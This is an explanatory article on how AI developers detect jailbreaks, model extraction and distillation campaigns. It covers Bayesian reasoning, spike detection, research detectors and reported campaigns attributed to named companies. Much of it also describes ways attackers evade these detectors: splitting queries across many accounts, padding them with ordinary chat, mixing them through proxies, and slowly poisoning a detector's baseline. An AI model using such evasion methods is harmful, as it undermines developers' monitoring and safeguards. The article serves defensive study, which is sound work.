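# How AI developers can tell that attackers have learned to exploit their model

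## What has to be inferred, and how weak signs add up

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They train the models to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network. They also keep their strongest models private, so customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back but never get a copy of the model. Some attackers look for prompts that make a model do what it should refuse. Others try to copy the model by questioning it, steal it, or get in through somebody else's account.

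Developers seldom see any of this happen, because attackers work out the prompt in private, train the copy on other machines, or pass the stolen file to people the developer has never heard of. Developers see only indirect signs, such as an odd pattern in the traffic, an advertisement on a criminal forum, an email from a researcher, or a rival's model that behaves oddly like their own. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation, so developers have to infer the cause from weak evidence. People who guard computer networks have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s.

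### What a developer can see

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about the safeguards on one of the company's Claude models, calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to answer requests that the company was blocking as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks, and expects people to find many minor ones.

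When somebody uses a jailbreak on the developer's own service, the request passes through the developer's servers. If the logs are complete, staff can look up the prompt, the answer, the account, the payment details, the network address, the time, and the verdict of the safety classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. But a good jailbreak gets past the classifier too, so its log entries carry no flag and are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones. Developing the technique usually leaves even less evidence, because an attacker can do it on another company's model, or on a freely downloadable one, before using it on the developer's service.

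The logs are often incomplete. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep the content of their requests. Other customers use a proxy service, which resells access to the model through accounts it controls, so the developer sees many people's requests under one account name.

Extraction means obtaining a model's capabilities, hidden reasoning or parameters by sending it queries. It is called illicit distillation when someone uses the answers to train another model without permission. The most valuable material for this is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Developers have reported real campaigns of this sort. A developer's logs can contain every question without showing whether the answers were used for training, because the training happens elsewhere. The pattern of questions may not settle the matter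 either, since a company comparing models before a purchase or an academic running a benchmark may also send tens of thousands of varied questions by script, and their traffic can look much like a distiller's.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer seeing any of the activity. The theft itself may leave traces on the developer's network, such as a very large file transfer at an unusual hour. After that, the developer has to rely on outside evidence. Leaked access is a much milder problem because a thief with a customer's password or access key still sends every request through the developer's servers. Those requests appear under the customer's name, however, and the only sign of the theft may be a change in the account's usual activity, such as a small accounting firm starting to send requests throughout the night.

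### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a researcher sends a developer a prompt that makes its model write working attack code, and the developer's staff confirm that it works. They now know that the model has a weakness. They would need separate evidence for each of three further claims: that an adversary has the technique, that someone is using it to do harm, and that it is spreading from one adversary to others.

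The easiest claim to establish, by far, is that a weakness exists, because anyone with the prompt can repeat the test. It is also the least informative. If every model has some jailbreak, as Anthropic believes, then finding another is little evidence of what criminals are currently doing. Yet a demonstrated weakness is vivid, and people tend to infer the other claims from it. For example, a bypass found by Amazon researchers was enough for the US government to put export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

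Developers can infer that an adversary has the technique only from evidence that ties it to a person, such as a forum post offering it, a copy of the prompt on a seized computer, or the same peculiar wording in the traffic of an account that staff already link to crime. Even then, the adversary may be saving the technique for later, since using it risks alerting the developer, who could then block it. A forum post can also reveal an adversary without revealing a weakness in the model, because the jailbreak being sold may not work.

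Malicious use can be hard to distinguish from testing. Ten successful requests for attack code might come from a criminal, a curious student, or a security firm checking its own defences, and the text of the requests may be identical. To establish malicious use, developers need evidence of the requester's purpose or of the consequences, such as the same code being found on a victim's network.

Counting accounts is most misleading when the question is whether a technique has spread from one attacker to another. If two hundred accounts start sending the same unusual prompt, one person may control them all, or several people may have found the same weakness separately, which happens when the weakness is obvious. To show spread, an investigator needs evidence that the attackers are different people and some sign that one got the technique from another, such as a copied spelling mistake.

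A conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. Suppose a developer has confirmed a weakness, and staff think there is a 50% chance that some adversary knows about it, a 50% chance that an adversary who knows about it is using it, and a 50% chance that a technique in use is also spreading. The probability that it is both in use and spreading is then one in eight.

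The jailbreak rating scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners has a similar gap. Its four criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The scores are a good guide to where staff should look first, but a jailbreak can get the top score on all four criteria before any attacker has used it.

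### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The standard tool for weighing a sign is Bayes' rule, which has a convenient form in odds. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a sign if exploitation is happening, divided by the probability of seeing it if exploitation is not happening. A ratio of 10 means the sign is ten times as likely when exploitation is happening. If the ratio is 1, the sign is not evidence either way, even if it looks suspicious. The odds before seeing the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common exploitation is.

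Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to an extraction campaign, and the developer has a detector that catches 90% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The detector flags 180 campaign accounts and about 1,000 of the other 999,800, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign.

The odds that an account belongs to the campaign start at 200 to 999,800, or about 1 to 5,000. The detector's likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.001, which is 900. Multiplying the two gives odds of 900 to 5,000, or 0.18 to 1, which is the same 15%. A ratio of 900 is very strong evidence, but the starting odds were so long that a flagged account is still probably not part of the campaign.

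If half of the campaign accounts also share some feature, such as a pattern in how their owners registered them, that appears in only 1% of innocent accounts, that feature has a likelihood ratio of 50. If it is also independent of the detector, meaning that flagged innocent accounts are no more likely to have it than unflagged ones, the odds that a flagged account belongs to the campaign rise from 0.18 to 9 when it has the feature, a probability of 90%. The feature appears in 90 of the 180 flagged campaign accounts and in about 10 of the 1,000 flagged innocent ones. But a developer who insists on both signs misses 110 of the 200 campaign accounts.

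That calculation assumes the second sign is independent of the first. Suppose the detector reacts to high volumes of scripted requests, and the other sign is activity at all hours of the night. Night-long activity may be rare across all innocent accounts, perhaps 1%, but it will be common among innocent accounts that have already been flagged, because those accounts run scripts that can work through the night. If a quarter of them show it, compared with half of the campaign accounts, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2, and the probability rises only from 15% to about 26%. Automation produced both signs, so treating them as independent would largely count the same evidence twice. If the second sign always accompanied the first, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would add nothing.

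| Evidence so far | Campaign accounts | Innocent accounts | Chance that an account is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 999,800 | 0.02% |
| Detector flag | 180 | about 1,000 | 15% |
| Flag and an independent sign | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| Flag and a sign with the same cause | 90 | about 250 | 26% |

In practice, the developer doesn't know that the campaign has 200 accounts. If it had 20, a flag from the same detector would be right less than 2% of the time, or about 47% with the independent sign added. If it had 2,000, the flag alone would be right 64% of the time. To interpret a company's count of flagged accounts, readers therefore also need an estimate of how many guilty accounts there were.

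This arithmetic has been familiar in computer security for a generation. Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate limits the performance of systems that monitor a computer network for intruders, and that a useful system needs a rate on the order of 1 in 100,000. Slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) reproduce a passage saying that the result "often surprises people, ourselves included", and give the example of a site with one security officer, 1,000,000 log records a day, and one or two intrusions that each produce ten records. With two intrusions, 20 of the million records come from attacks. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms will be right. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it will raise about 10 false alarms, and two alarms in three will be right. *The Base-Rate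 Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a later version of Axelsson's work, warns that the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

A block from a safety classifier is poor evidence that the user meant harm if the developer has deliberately set the classifier to block too much. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This makes sense for blocking, because a wrong block only causes an honest user some annoyance. But it also makes harmless requests more likely to be blocked, which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio and so weakens a block as evidence of intent.

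If an alarm is right 15% of the time, closing all 1,180 flagged accounts would punish about 1,000 innocent customers, but ignoring the alarm would waste the detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a mathematical study of this dilemma in ordinary network security, proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for responding to signals without acting on every one. Further signs may appear while an AI developer waits, but the campaign also keeps collecting answers.

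### Sudden rises

Much of the evidence is a change over time. A developer can use software to sort incoming prompts into clusters of similar wording and count the prompts in each cluster every day. If a jailbreak starts to circulate, the cluster that contains it should grow.

Suppose a cluster that averages 4 uses a day has 15 on Tuesday. To judge how surprising that is, analysts usually start with the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 4, the chance of exactly k uses in a day is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!, and adding this up for 15 and above gives about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. An analyst watching only that cluster would be right to take notice.

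The developer, however, is watching 50,000 clusters. Each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting off this kind of alarm on a day when nothing is wrong, so there will be an average of one false alarm a day. If a real jailbreak sets off the same alarm about once a week, then about one alarm in eight is real. Raising the threshold from 15 uses to 18 would cut false alarms to about one every eleven weeks, but the developer would miss some smaller outbreaks.

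These figures assume a Poisson model, but real traffic is more clumped because people copy one another, scripts retry failed requests, and teachers set a whole class the same exercise. In a Poisson model, the variance of the daily count equals its average, here 4. If the variance were 12, under a common model for clumped counts (the negative binomial), the chance of 15 or more uses in a day would be about 1.4%, and the 50,000 clusters would produce nearly 700 false alarms every day. The threshold therefore has to be based on how much the cluster's own count has varied in the past, because a textbook formula applied to the average will set it far too low.

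A daily threshold also misses slow growth. Suppose that the cluster's true average doubles from 4 to 8 and stays there. A day with 15 uses is still rare at that level, and the alarm would take about two months to go off on average. Cumulative-sum detection, usually shortened to CUSUM, handles this case better by keeping a running total of the excess. The analyst picks a reference value between the normal level and the level worth catching, here 6, and updates the total each day:

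new total = old total + today's count − 6, or 0 if that comes out negative

Normally the count averages 4, so the total loses about 2 a day and keeps falling back to zero. After the change it gains about 2 a day. If the analyst sets the alarm at 15 and the next seven days bring 7, 9, 8, 6, 10, 8 and 9 uses, the total goes 1, 4, 6, 6, 10, 12, 15. The alarm goes off on the seventh day, although no single day came near the old threshold. A lower alarm level would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms, which the developer again has to multiply by 50,000.

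Either method can establish only that something changed, not why. A new model release brings in users who try many things at once. A viral post may lead thousands of people to repeat a trick from a screenshot, most of them once and for fun. A researcher testing a model's safeguards sends systematic variations on a forbidden request, as an attacker would. Sometimes the developer causes the change. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon finding flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the number of flagged requests would have risen even if users' behavior had not changed.

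To distinguish between explanations for a spike, developers can check what else each would produce. A release should cause spikes in many unrelated clusters on the same day. A viral post should bring many accounts that make one or two attempts each, and then the activity should fade. A researcher's test probably comes from a handful of accounts, covers one category of harm after another, and stops. If criminals are using a jailbreak, a small group of accounts might return to the same technique with requests that build on one another towards some goal. None of these patterns is certain, but each is a separate sign with its own likelihood ratio, and together they can shift the odds much further than the height of the spike.

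### When the exploiter hides the evidence

The signs discussed so far are weak by accident, but an exploiter who wants to keep an advantage will also weaken them on purpose. The best-documented case is from the Second World War, when British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Hinsley (1993), *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, is a talk by a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British intelligence. He explained that before the British sank a supply ship bound for North Africa, one of their aircraft or submarines had to sight it and send a report that the enemy would intercept. The crew did not know they had been placed there deliberately. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. As cover in the Atlantic, British airmen under interrogation spread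 tales of a radar that could find a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. The German navy held inquiries, and one led by Admiral Erhard Maertens concluded that breaking the cipher was practically impossible because it would require four unlikely things to happen together. The abstract of Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a study of the surviving investigations, describes how investigators used flawed methods, refused to take rather obvious signs seriously, and blamed Allied agents and above all radar.

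The cover stories raised the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of losing ships with the cipher intact. A lost ship is evidence of a broken cipher only to the extent that the loss would otherwise be unlikely, and once German officers believed in 400 submarines and all-seeing radar, they expected to lose ships anyway. In *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter from their own history, US Navy codebreakers reviewed 48 major U-boat meetings at sea between September 1943 and March 1944 and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. They judged that even this record was too irregular to force an enemy who thought Allied patrols were everywhere to conclude that the cipher was broken. The Germans became more seriously alarmed in March 1944, when a tanker was sunk in the Indian Ocean a month after another supply ship. These losses were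 much stronger evidence because the area was so remote that chance patrols were a poor explanation. Within days the German navy began to send out special cipher settings. An exhaustive investigation followed, and apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by taking bearings on their radio signals.

Historians disagree about how much the Germans knew. Hinsley thought they never realised that the Allies were reading Enigma traffic. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article from inside the US National Security Agency, concluded from captured war diaries that by 1944 the Germans were acting and speaking as if they knew, but blamed traitors or captured keys. If Meyer is right, they had noticed the exploitation but misjudged the method. They put enormous effort into guarding and subdividing the keys, which made the codebreakers' work harder, but they kept using the machine. An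 AI developer could make the same mistake by blaming strange traffic on stolen passwords when the attacker has found a universal jailbreak.

The case also shows why a lack of signs is little reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is exploiting its model, and then sees no sign of it for a month. If its monitoring would catch a careless exploiter nine times in ten within a month, the probability of careless exploitation falls to about 9%. If the exploiter is careful and the monitoring would catch only one in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%, so the quiet month is very weak evidence against the exploiters the developer has most reason to worry about.

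The German navy did have one source of evidence that no cover story could distort, the Enigma machine itself. In 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months, by Meyer's account, Frowein had shown that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered changes to the machine's rotors, but the changes came too late to matter.

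## Laboratory tests of detectors that watch for suspicious queries

Researchers test detectors by playing the attacker, much as Frowein measured Enigma's weakness by attacking the machine himself. Because they know which queries belong to the attack, they can count how many the detector catches and how often it flags an honest user.

### Distances between one client's queries

The best-known early detector, PRADA, was meant to catch people copying image classifiers, which are models that assign pictures labels such as "stop sign". Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *PRADA*, reasoned that an attacker with few real pictures has to make more by altering them in controlled steps, so the distances between many of the queries will take only a few fixed values. An honest client's pictures should vary more naturally, and the distances between them should roughly follow a normal distribution,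 or bell curve.

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. When a picture arrives, the model labels it, and PRADA measures the distance, pixel by pixel, to the nearest picture in a stored set of the client's earlier queries with the same label. That smallest distance goes on a list. The picture itself joins the stored set only if it is not unusually close to one already there, which saves memory. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how well numbers fit a bell curve:

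W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ depend on the values expected in an ordered sample from a normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a normal distribution poorly. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold the developer chooses.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, a detector with a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms in simulated honest traffic. It caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, almost as soon as the attacker switched from real pictures to altered ones. A third attack, which began with 5,000 random images, went undetected for 5,560 queries. Even the early detections came rather late, since the researchers estimated that the copy made by the strongest attack already had an agreement score of 83% with the original.

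Attacks were harder to detect when the model classified traffic signs. The threshold that avoided all false alarms missed the researchers' own new attack, because the attack's large alterations happened to produce distances like those between real photographs. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries and raised false alarms in only 0.1% of the blocks of 50 honest queries. But that figure excludes honest queries from a car that photographs each sign repeatedly as it drives closer, and these set off many false alarms.

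The researchers also estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold would need at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones to hide. Several simple ways of making the dummy queries failed. Opening more accounts is an easier way to avoid detection. PRADA checks each client separately, and the paper *PRADA* concedes that an attacker with enough clients can get past it.

### Queries that look natural

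An attacker can also download a large collection of ordinary photographs and send them unaltered, even if they have nothing to do with the model's task. Atli and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, copied five complex classifiers this way. The copies had accuracies of 53.5% to 94.8%, and the team pointed out that nobody had built a detector for this attack. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, judged that PRADA could not catch such attackers, and a retest in *D-ADD* (2025) also found PRADA insensitive to them.

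Pal and colleagues proposed a detector that compares a client's last 100 pictures, as a group, with the model's training pictures. On three image tasks, it separated honest users from every type of attacker tested, including those who sent unrelated photographs. This works because honest users of a traffic-sign model, for example, should mostly send it traffic signs. People ask a chatbot about almost anything, so off-topic queries can't be defined in the same way.

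For language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compared new traffic with past traffic. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from many accounts, and converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the window and batches of past honest queries:

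MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones. The detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught 59.0% of windows when 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% when 10% did, and all of them when 25% or more did. In a test on five of the pairings, with attackers sending 5% of the queries, detection fell from 74.4% to 1.2% when the window shrank from 1,500 queries to 100. They also ran PRADA's original test on text queries, where it flagged 51.6% of honest users' streams and 49.0% of attackers'. Its likelihood ratio was therefore slightly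 below 1, so an alarm was not evidence of an attack. A version that they adapted to windows of traffic caught 77.8% of windows that held only attack queries and flagged 7.3% of honest ones.

In a test with film reviews, detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70% when the attacker chose queries that resembled honest traffic, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. Detection suffered far more when attack queries made up 5% of the past traffic that the detector used as its supposedly honest reference. The detector then flagged 62.7% of clean windows and caught only 0.3% of windows that also contained 5% attack queries, because those windows now looked normal.

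### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the MMD test on real conversations with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues took their honest queries mostly from fixed datasets, so one honest batch looked much like another. Real traffic changes from week to week as users follow the news, share homework and run scripts.

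The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each scrambled network address as an account. In each test week, 50 invented accounts replaced real ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, and none sent more than a typical user. Khilar developed the detectors on one set of weeks, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks.

The most robust detector first summarises the topics of each account's queries and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. That leaves a vector y, whose direction shows which topics the account favours more than usual and whose length shows how strongly. An attacker can shorten the vector by padding the account with ordinary chat. The detector therefore discards the length and, for every pair of accounts a and b, computes only how far the directions agree:

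similarity = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|)

It finds the group of accounts that agree most strongly and raises an alarm if that group scores higher than nearly all the most suspicious groups from past weeks. Khilar used whole past weeks because shuffling users between weeks would break up groups of honest people who ask similar things.

To measure what each campaign was worth to the attacker, Khilar trained a small model, the student, on 3,000 of its questions and answers, and recorded the improvement on school maths problems. In the main test on the 17 later weeks, with false alarms at about 2%, the results were:

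| What the 50 accounts sent | Weeks in which the detector caught them | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a maths dataset | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary chat | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' messages, chosen to favour maths | 4% | 2.2 points |

Detectors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing, though Khilar tried them only on the development weeks. Hiding from the better detector greatly reduced the attacker's gain, and no campaign that escaped every detector kept more than 42% of the undisguised campaign's gain. But this result comes from one student that started with almost no skill at maths, and some of the differences amount to only a few problems. A more capable student, which only had to learn the format of the answers, gained as much from disguised queries as from undisguised ones.

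Khilar also proved a limit on any detector of this kind. Suppose that in 10% of weeks some group of honest users behaves exactly as the campaign would. The detector cannot flag the campaign without flagging those users too, so if it may raise false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. One such group was ten accounts that ran a standard set of maths questions, as a customer might when comparing models. They set off the detector every week.

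A simpler detector in the same study named groups that consisted almost entirely of guilty accounts, but they included only 12% to 31% of the campaign. A month later, Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to find the rest from timing alone. A distiller's software usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer and then moves to another account. If eight workers share 40 accounts, the accounts have to take turns, and the number busy at any moment hardly changes. One measure of this is:

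R = variance of the number of busy requests across the group / sum of the variances for the separate accounts

R is about 1 for independent users and about 0.2 for eight workers who are each busy 80% of the time and pick accounts at random.

Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted that of the known accounts. Khilar scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, the AUC reached 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. It was only 0.72 when the workers went through the accounts in strict rotation, and 0.5 when each AI agent kept one account for a whole task. Innocent people can rank near the top even when the AUC is high. In one test with an AUC above 0.9, 28%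 of the top-ranked accounts did not belong to the campaign.

Khilar's timing tests still detected a rotating campaign when the attacker added random delays of up to 30 seconds, but not when each worker had its own account, because the traffic then looked like a set of ordinary batch jobs. The attacker loses little by using separate accounts unless the developer limits each one tightly. Timing also cannot distinguish a distiller from a company that spreads its own work over several accounts. Khilar included one such company in the tests, and the method linked its accounts perfectly.

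### Signs inside the model

A jailbreak may take only one prompt, which leaves no pattern across queries. The developer can still examine the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, recorded this activity in eight open models and compressed each layer's record to 20 numbers per prompt. A simple classifier trained on these compressed records reliably separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts, even with records from early layers.

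They then used the signal to disrupt the model's answers to suspected jailbreaks. In a version of Meta's Llama model stripped of its safety training, they skipped any layer whose classifier gave a probability of jailbreak above 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as stopped, but also disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and the researchers did not test prompts found by automated search.

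Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a sign that needs no trained classifier. At each word or word fragment in a prompt, they estimated from a middle layer what the model expected next, and calculated its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible continuation. The average uncertainty was a poor guide, but its trend was better. In Llama and Qwen, a Chinese open model, harmful prompts made it fall more steadily from word to word, and this sign had an average AUC of 0.94.

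That average came from comparisons with ordinary harmless prompts. When the researchers used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUC fell to about 0.35, meaning the sign tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The sign seems to reflect how a prompt was built more than what the user wanted. The researchers did not check whether the harmful prompts got past the models' safeguards, and they describe the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

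Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag only individual prompts, so it could show that someone was using a jailbreak but not that the technique was spreading.

### Learning from a few examples

Once a developer has seen a jailbreak, it can try to block similar ones too. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write many variations on each observed jailbreak and then trained a classifier to block them. With one example of each strategy, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. The weaker protection against less similar attacks matters because an attacker whose prompt stops working will change it. The method also depends on somebody noticing the first example, though a developer could run the new classifier over its old logs to check whether anyone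 had used the technique earlier.

Clio, which Anthropic built in 2024, may help find unfamiliar patterns. It uses a language model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and writes a description of each group, so that staff can see what people are doing without reading their chats. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can map a model's common uses, but it can also group a jailbreak under a common topic such as debugging. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few accounts, which could remove a technique that only three people know.

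### Rare campaigns and attackers who study the detector

In Khilar's tests on separate weeks, the guilty accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts being monitored. For comparison, 50 guilty accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. In one series, detection fell from 100% at a share of 20% to zero at 0.5%. The guilty accounts would still have scored high enough as a group to raise an alarm, but the detector no longer selected that group for scoring from among so many accounts.

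Small experiments also leave false-alarm rates uncertain. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and those from the same week share the same users and news. If each week counts as one observation, the true rate could be as high as 12%, whereas 960 independent windows would suggest a rate below 0.3%.

An attacker who knows how a detector learns can also build up an attack slowly, so that the detector learns to treat it as normal. Khilar simulated a campaign that started small and grew during the weeks of traffic the detectors learned from. The most robust detector's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and another's fell from 80% to 2%. A developer can guard against this by comparing new traffic with an old, trusted sample, but the sample slowly goes out of date as honest use changes.

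Researchers can test detectors only against attacks they think of, and PRADA did well until attackers began to send ordinary photographs. Proxy services may be a similar problem for the newer detectors, because they can mix a distiller's questions with requests from real customers. Khilar did not simulate a proxy service, and suspects that no detector could expose one from the queries alone.

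## Signs of copying in providers' own logs

Besides the text of queries, a developer's logs show when a user opened an account, how they paid, and where their requests seemed to come from. These details can expose a copying campaign whose queries look ordinary. Most such public evidence comes from Anthropic, which accused three Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation in February 2026 and had accused seven by September.

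### What a campaign looks like in the traffic

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that instructs the model to act as "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and to support its findings with complete reasoning. A consultant might send the same prompt for legitimate work. It suggests copying when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

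One copy of that prompt has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because honest analysts write similar prompts. Even a thousand copies might come from a company whose data-analysis app attaches the same instructions to every customer's question. But that company would normally send them all through its own account. It would have no reason to divide them among hundreds of accounts in different names unless Anthropic refused to sell to it.

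Distillers want the skills that are most expensive to develop, so their requests concentrate on coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, while ordinary customers also ask for things like recipes and speeches. Users of accounts that Anthropic linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A lab can use these grades to train its own model by rewarding it for answers that score well. The users also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, which produces reasoning traces in bulk.

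The DeepSeek accounts also sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or dividing work among accounts. Khilar used timing tests to look for the same behaviour. A shared payment card suggests that one person or organisation is behind several accounts, but it doesn't show what the accounts are for. An honest company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card.

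Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs bought it through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

A ban can also help a developer link groups of accounts to each other. Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, according to its September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). If a second group of accounts takes up the same work soon after the first is banned, the two probably serve the same customer. Coincidence is unlikely because the developer chose when to impose the ban.

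### The campaigns that Anthropic has reported

In February, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. MiniMax was responsible for most of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The later figure covers more of the summer and may also include traffic that staff had not yet traced to Alibaba when they wrote the letter, but Anthropic does not explain how the two counts relate.

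| Company | February report | September report | Period of September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
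| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | | |

The September totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor guide to which campaign was most intense. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Readers also can't tell how much of the rise since February reflects more copying and how much better detection.

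The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. One captured reasoning trace can therefore produce several exchanges, so the total overstates the number of separate answers copied. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their own training systems.

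The report accuses a seventh company, SenseTime, without giving a count. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. No traffic detector could have recognised those conversations as distillation, because they came from ordinary users who had nothing to do with SenseTime. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's own logs recorded some of the training work.

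### Signs that a distiller is learning

Campaigns can change in ways that suggest their operators are learning what works. In the clearest example, a lab that Anthropic does not name sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

When attackers test many techniques and then run a campaign with the ones that work, a developer could recognise the change by tracking the variety of techniques and their success rate. In the trial, nearly every request is different and nearly every one fails, whereas most requests in the campaign use a few techniques and succeed. For example, 60 of 12,000 trial requests might work (0.5%), followed by 100,000 requests that use only five of those 60 techniques and succeed 90% of the time. A safety researcher might well run the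 trial, but would have little reason to then collect reasoning traces on that scale.

The match between the trial and the campaign is weaker evidence that the same people ran both. Any successful campaign uses techniques that work, so its techniques will tend to be among those that succeeded in the trial, even if different people ran the two. Shared accounts or the same peculiar wording would be stronger evidence. Anthropic has not published the evidence that connected the trial to the campaign.

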